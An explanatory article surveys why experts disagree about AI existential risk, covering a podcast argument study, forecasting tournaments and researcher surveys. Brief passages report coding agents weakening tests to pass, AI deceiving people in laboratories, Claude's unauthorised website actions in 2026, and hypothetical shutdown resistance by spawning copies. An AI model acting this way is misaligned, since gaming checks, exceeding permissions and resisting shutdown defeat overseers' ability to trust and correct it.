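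## Where the two sides disagree and what has changed minds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun has put it below 1 percent. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

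*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, compares the two men. Scientists and technologists often talk on the podcast for two or three hours. The study's 29 September 2026 version covers nearly all of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

### Sorting the arguments from a podcast

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and effects. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. For example, LeCun's statement that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to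 manipulate them is a forecast. His statement that the assistant will block such attacks, as a spam filter blocks junk mail, is a claim about causes.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of the pairs as inconsistent. For these pairs, they searched for the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were settled. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four of these depended on how gradually AI's abilities will grow.

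The table compares how often each type of premise appeared with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
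| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk are about causes and forecasts. The models classed almost a fifth as factual, though some of these are hardly disputes about facts. In one of these, LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance. They are really arguing about whether the past is a good guide to this risk.

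Nearly half of the root disagreements in the debate about jobs are about forecasts. Seventeen guests argued that automating routine tasks moves people into more demanding work, as it has before. The pessimists often accepted that this had happened in the past but thought it would not happen again, because AI can now do the thinking too.

Many of these opponents did not contradict each other. Only 37 percent of the opposed pairs about jobs were incompatible, less than half the share for existential risk. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman sees this as a transition to a richer society and no cause for concern, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements concern values, which is more than the low average across pairs. One is whether a change that benefits people on average calls for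 urgent help for those it hurts.

These percentages are less exact than they look. They describe only the guests one host chose for one podcast. Each optimistic conclusion about existential risk also appears in up to 106 pairs, so a guest who drew several conclusions can strongly affect the results. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from summaries written by the models and did not check how the models classified the disagreements. The models inferred about 42 percent of the value judgements without guests having stated them, so the finding that values matter little rests partly on guesses.

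### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together sceptics and worried experts to answer each other's arguments. It recruited eleven people for each side. The worried group were specialists recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in many fields.

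For eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

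| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

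The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. This last difference would be hard to place in the podcast study's categories, because it concerns how much weight an argument deserves rather than whether its premises are true. Two people could agree on every premise and still disagree about the conclusion for this reason.

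The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a huge fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. The sceptics thought a catastrophe before 2100 very unlikely, but many of them still considered their own small figures for this century worryingly high.

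An earlier and larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups largely agreed on subjects with plenty of past data, such as global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

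Such stubbornness is fairly common among experts. Researchers have also organised joint projects between scientific opponents in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which is impossible when the question is human extinction.

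Some of the tournament's other forecasts can now be checked, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had on average given the advances that occurred a 9.7 percent chance, and specialists had given them 24.6 percent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn against people, a question on which neither group has a track record.

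### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Some risk researchers suspect that sceptical experts have never studied the case for worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. It asked whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about instrumental goals. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it.

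The people who knew least were also the least worried. The survey asked whether respondents were familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who were, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Even that may partly reflect the safety researchers, about one in ten respondents, who know these terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. People can also know an idea without knowing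 its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence".

Field also gave each participant one of four texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project are better evidence, because they studied the arguments for about 80 hours and remained sceptical.

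Field's respondents were more willing to support safety work than these differences suggest. Although 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17 percent thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

### What larger surveys of researchers found

Two larger surveys seem to give opposite results. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When they asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large figures.

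The newest large survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, published in March 2026. It draws on 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents were asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate a probability. About 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent).

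O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately. Including them would raise the share worried mainly about losing control to about 8 percent at most, still a small minority. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of future catastrophe can still be more worried about fraud happening now. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 97 percent of researchers rule out extinction.

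Each survey has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from the point of view of people who expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, while O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4 percent of those they invited.

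With response rates this low, the result can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Even before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51 percent of researchers considered AGI inevitable. About 5 percent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think AGI inevitable. This fits the podcast study, in which expectations about the technology divided people more than values did. However, all these surveys predate the mathematical breakthroughs and break-ins of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

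### People who changed their minds

Progress in AI seems to have changed more minds than debate has. Yoshua Bengio has said that the speed of recent advances surprised him and led him to raise his estimate of the danger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

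Patel changed his forecast of when AI will become extremely capable, which is a separate question from how it will behave. His reasoning also depends on progress in mathematics carrying over to work that computers cannot check as easily. Still, he revised his view when events went against it, as people in a dispute about forecasts should.

In 2023, Neil deGrasse Tyson was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He ended the March 2026 debate at the American Museum of Natural History by saying that society absorbs ordinary AI, but that no one should build superintelligence. He now agrees with Nate Soares on the second point. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because his earlier reassurances were mostly about work and everyday technology. His position shows that someone can accept the argument from history for ordinary machines and reject it for a machine far more intelligent than people.

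Other people have become less worried. Six of the eleven worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project lowered their estimates over the eight weeks. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They thought people were more likely to do something about the risk, not that AI was safer than they had believed. Such optimism can fade quickly if governments lose interest, and it would have been harder to maintain in the week when President Trump called the danger a hoax.

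Language models have also reassured some people because they understand instructions better than early warnings suggested. Those warnings often used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it from flooding the house. Today's models usually understand ordinary requests, which is good evidence against the fear of a machine that takes every order literally. It is weaker evidence against the fear of a model that understands a request and still takes a shortcut, as programming agents have done when they weakened the tests they were supposed to pass.

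### Whether anything could refute the fear

Some critics say that nothing could change the minds of the most worried people, because their theory fits whatever happens. They would take an AI's misbehavior as confirmation of the danger, and its good behavior as a sign that it may be hiding its aims. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They also complain that there is no standard argument to answer, and that the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares does not contain the evidence its title implies. They have a stake in the matter, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

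The book's central claim would be proved false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive and in charge many years later. But this test cannot help anyone decide beforehand whether to build one. The charge that the claim is irrefutable is therefore better understood as a demand for predictions that people can check before it is too late.

A correct prediction favours the worried side only over sceptics who thought the outcome less likely. Suppose a worried researcher had given a 90 percent chance that AI agents would sometimes get around restrictions by 2026. One sceptic, who thought AI would remain a passive tool, gave 30 percent. Another, who expected capable but flawed agents that engineers would gradually fix, also gave 90 percent. It then happened. A listener who had found all three equally believable should now find the worried researcher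 three times as credible as the first sceptic, but no more credible than the second, who had given the same probability.

Barnett and colleagues are probably closer to the second sceptic. Erdil, for instance, thinks an intelligence explosion within a few years is possible. The worried side makes few predictions that opponents like these would not also make. But if nothing observable before superintelligence would distinguish the two views, the optimistic view is as hard to refute as the pessimistic one, and neither side can claim that the evidence so far supports its view.

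The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticises putting a number on the danger. Researchers may know that an AI system deceives people in a laboratory, but they have no tested model for getting from that finding to a 15 percent chance of extinction. During the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could put data on hospital admissions into their models and compare the predictions with actual deaths. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.12 percent.

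### What would change each side's mind

The most useful reply to the charge is to say in advance what would count as evidence, and some people on both sides have done so.

| Who | What would count |
|---|---|
| Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project | Evaluators find by 2030 that AI systems can operate on their own and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment |
| Worried experts in the same project | Evaluators find no such abilities by 2030 |
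| Gary Marcus | A careful account of how a superintelligence would manage to kill everyone |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests |
| Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support |

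The entry for Narayanan and Kapoor follows from their published predictions; they have not promised to change their minds. The last entry is a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark defended it in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence until there is real agreement that people can control it. The statement dates from October 2025 and does not specify how many scientists would have to agree. Because experts are so divided, people could argue about whether the condition had been met for as long as they have argued about the danger.

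The institute's participants expected one of the best tests they could find, whether AI can resist shutdown, to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A test narrows the gap on average only if the two sides expect different results. For example, both might think there is a 20 percent chance that AI will show the ability. A worried person who puts the risk at 25 percent would move to 35 if it did and to 22.5 if it didn't, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent would move to 3 or to 0.5. The gap would be 32 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average gap would be 24 points, the same as before the test.

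The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as passing the test. An AI that rented computers from several companies and restarted itself whenever someone shut down one copy would satisfy a loose reading of "resist being shut down". A strict reading might require it to break into secure data centres and keep running there unnoticed, which would be much harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware. Claude's unauthorised actions on real websites in 2026 would satisfy neither reading, because people could stop them once they noticed. Another good predictor for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds.
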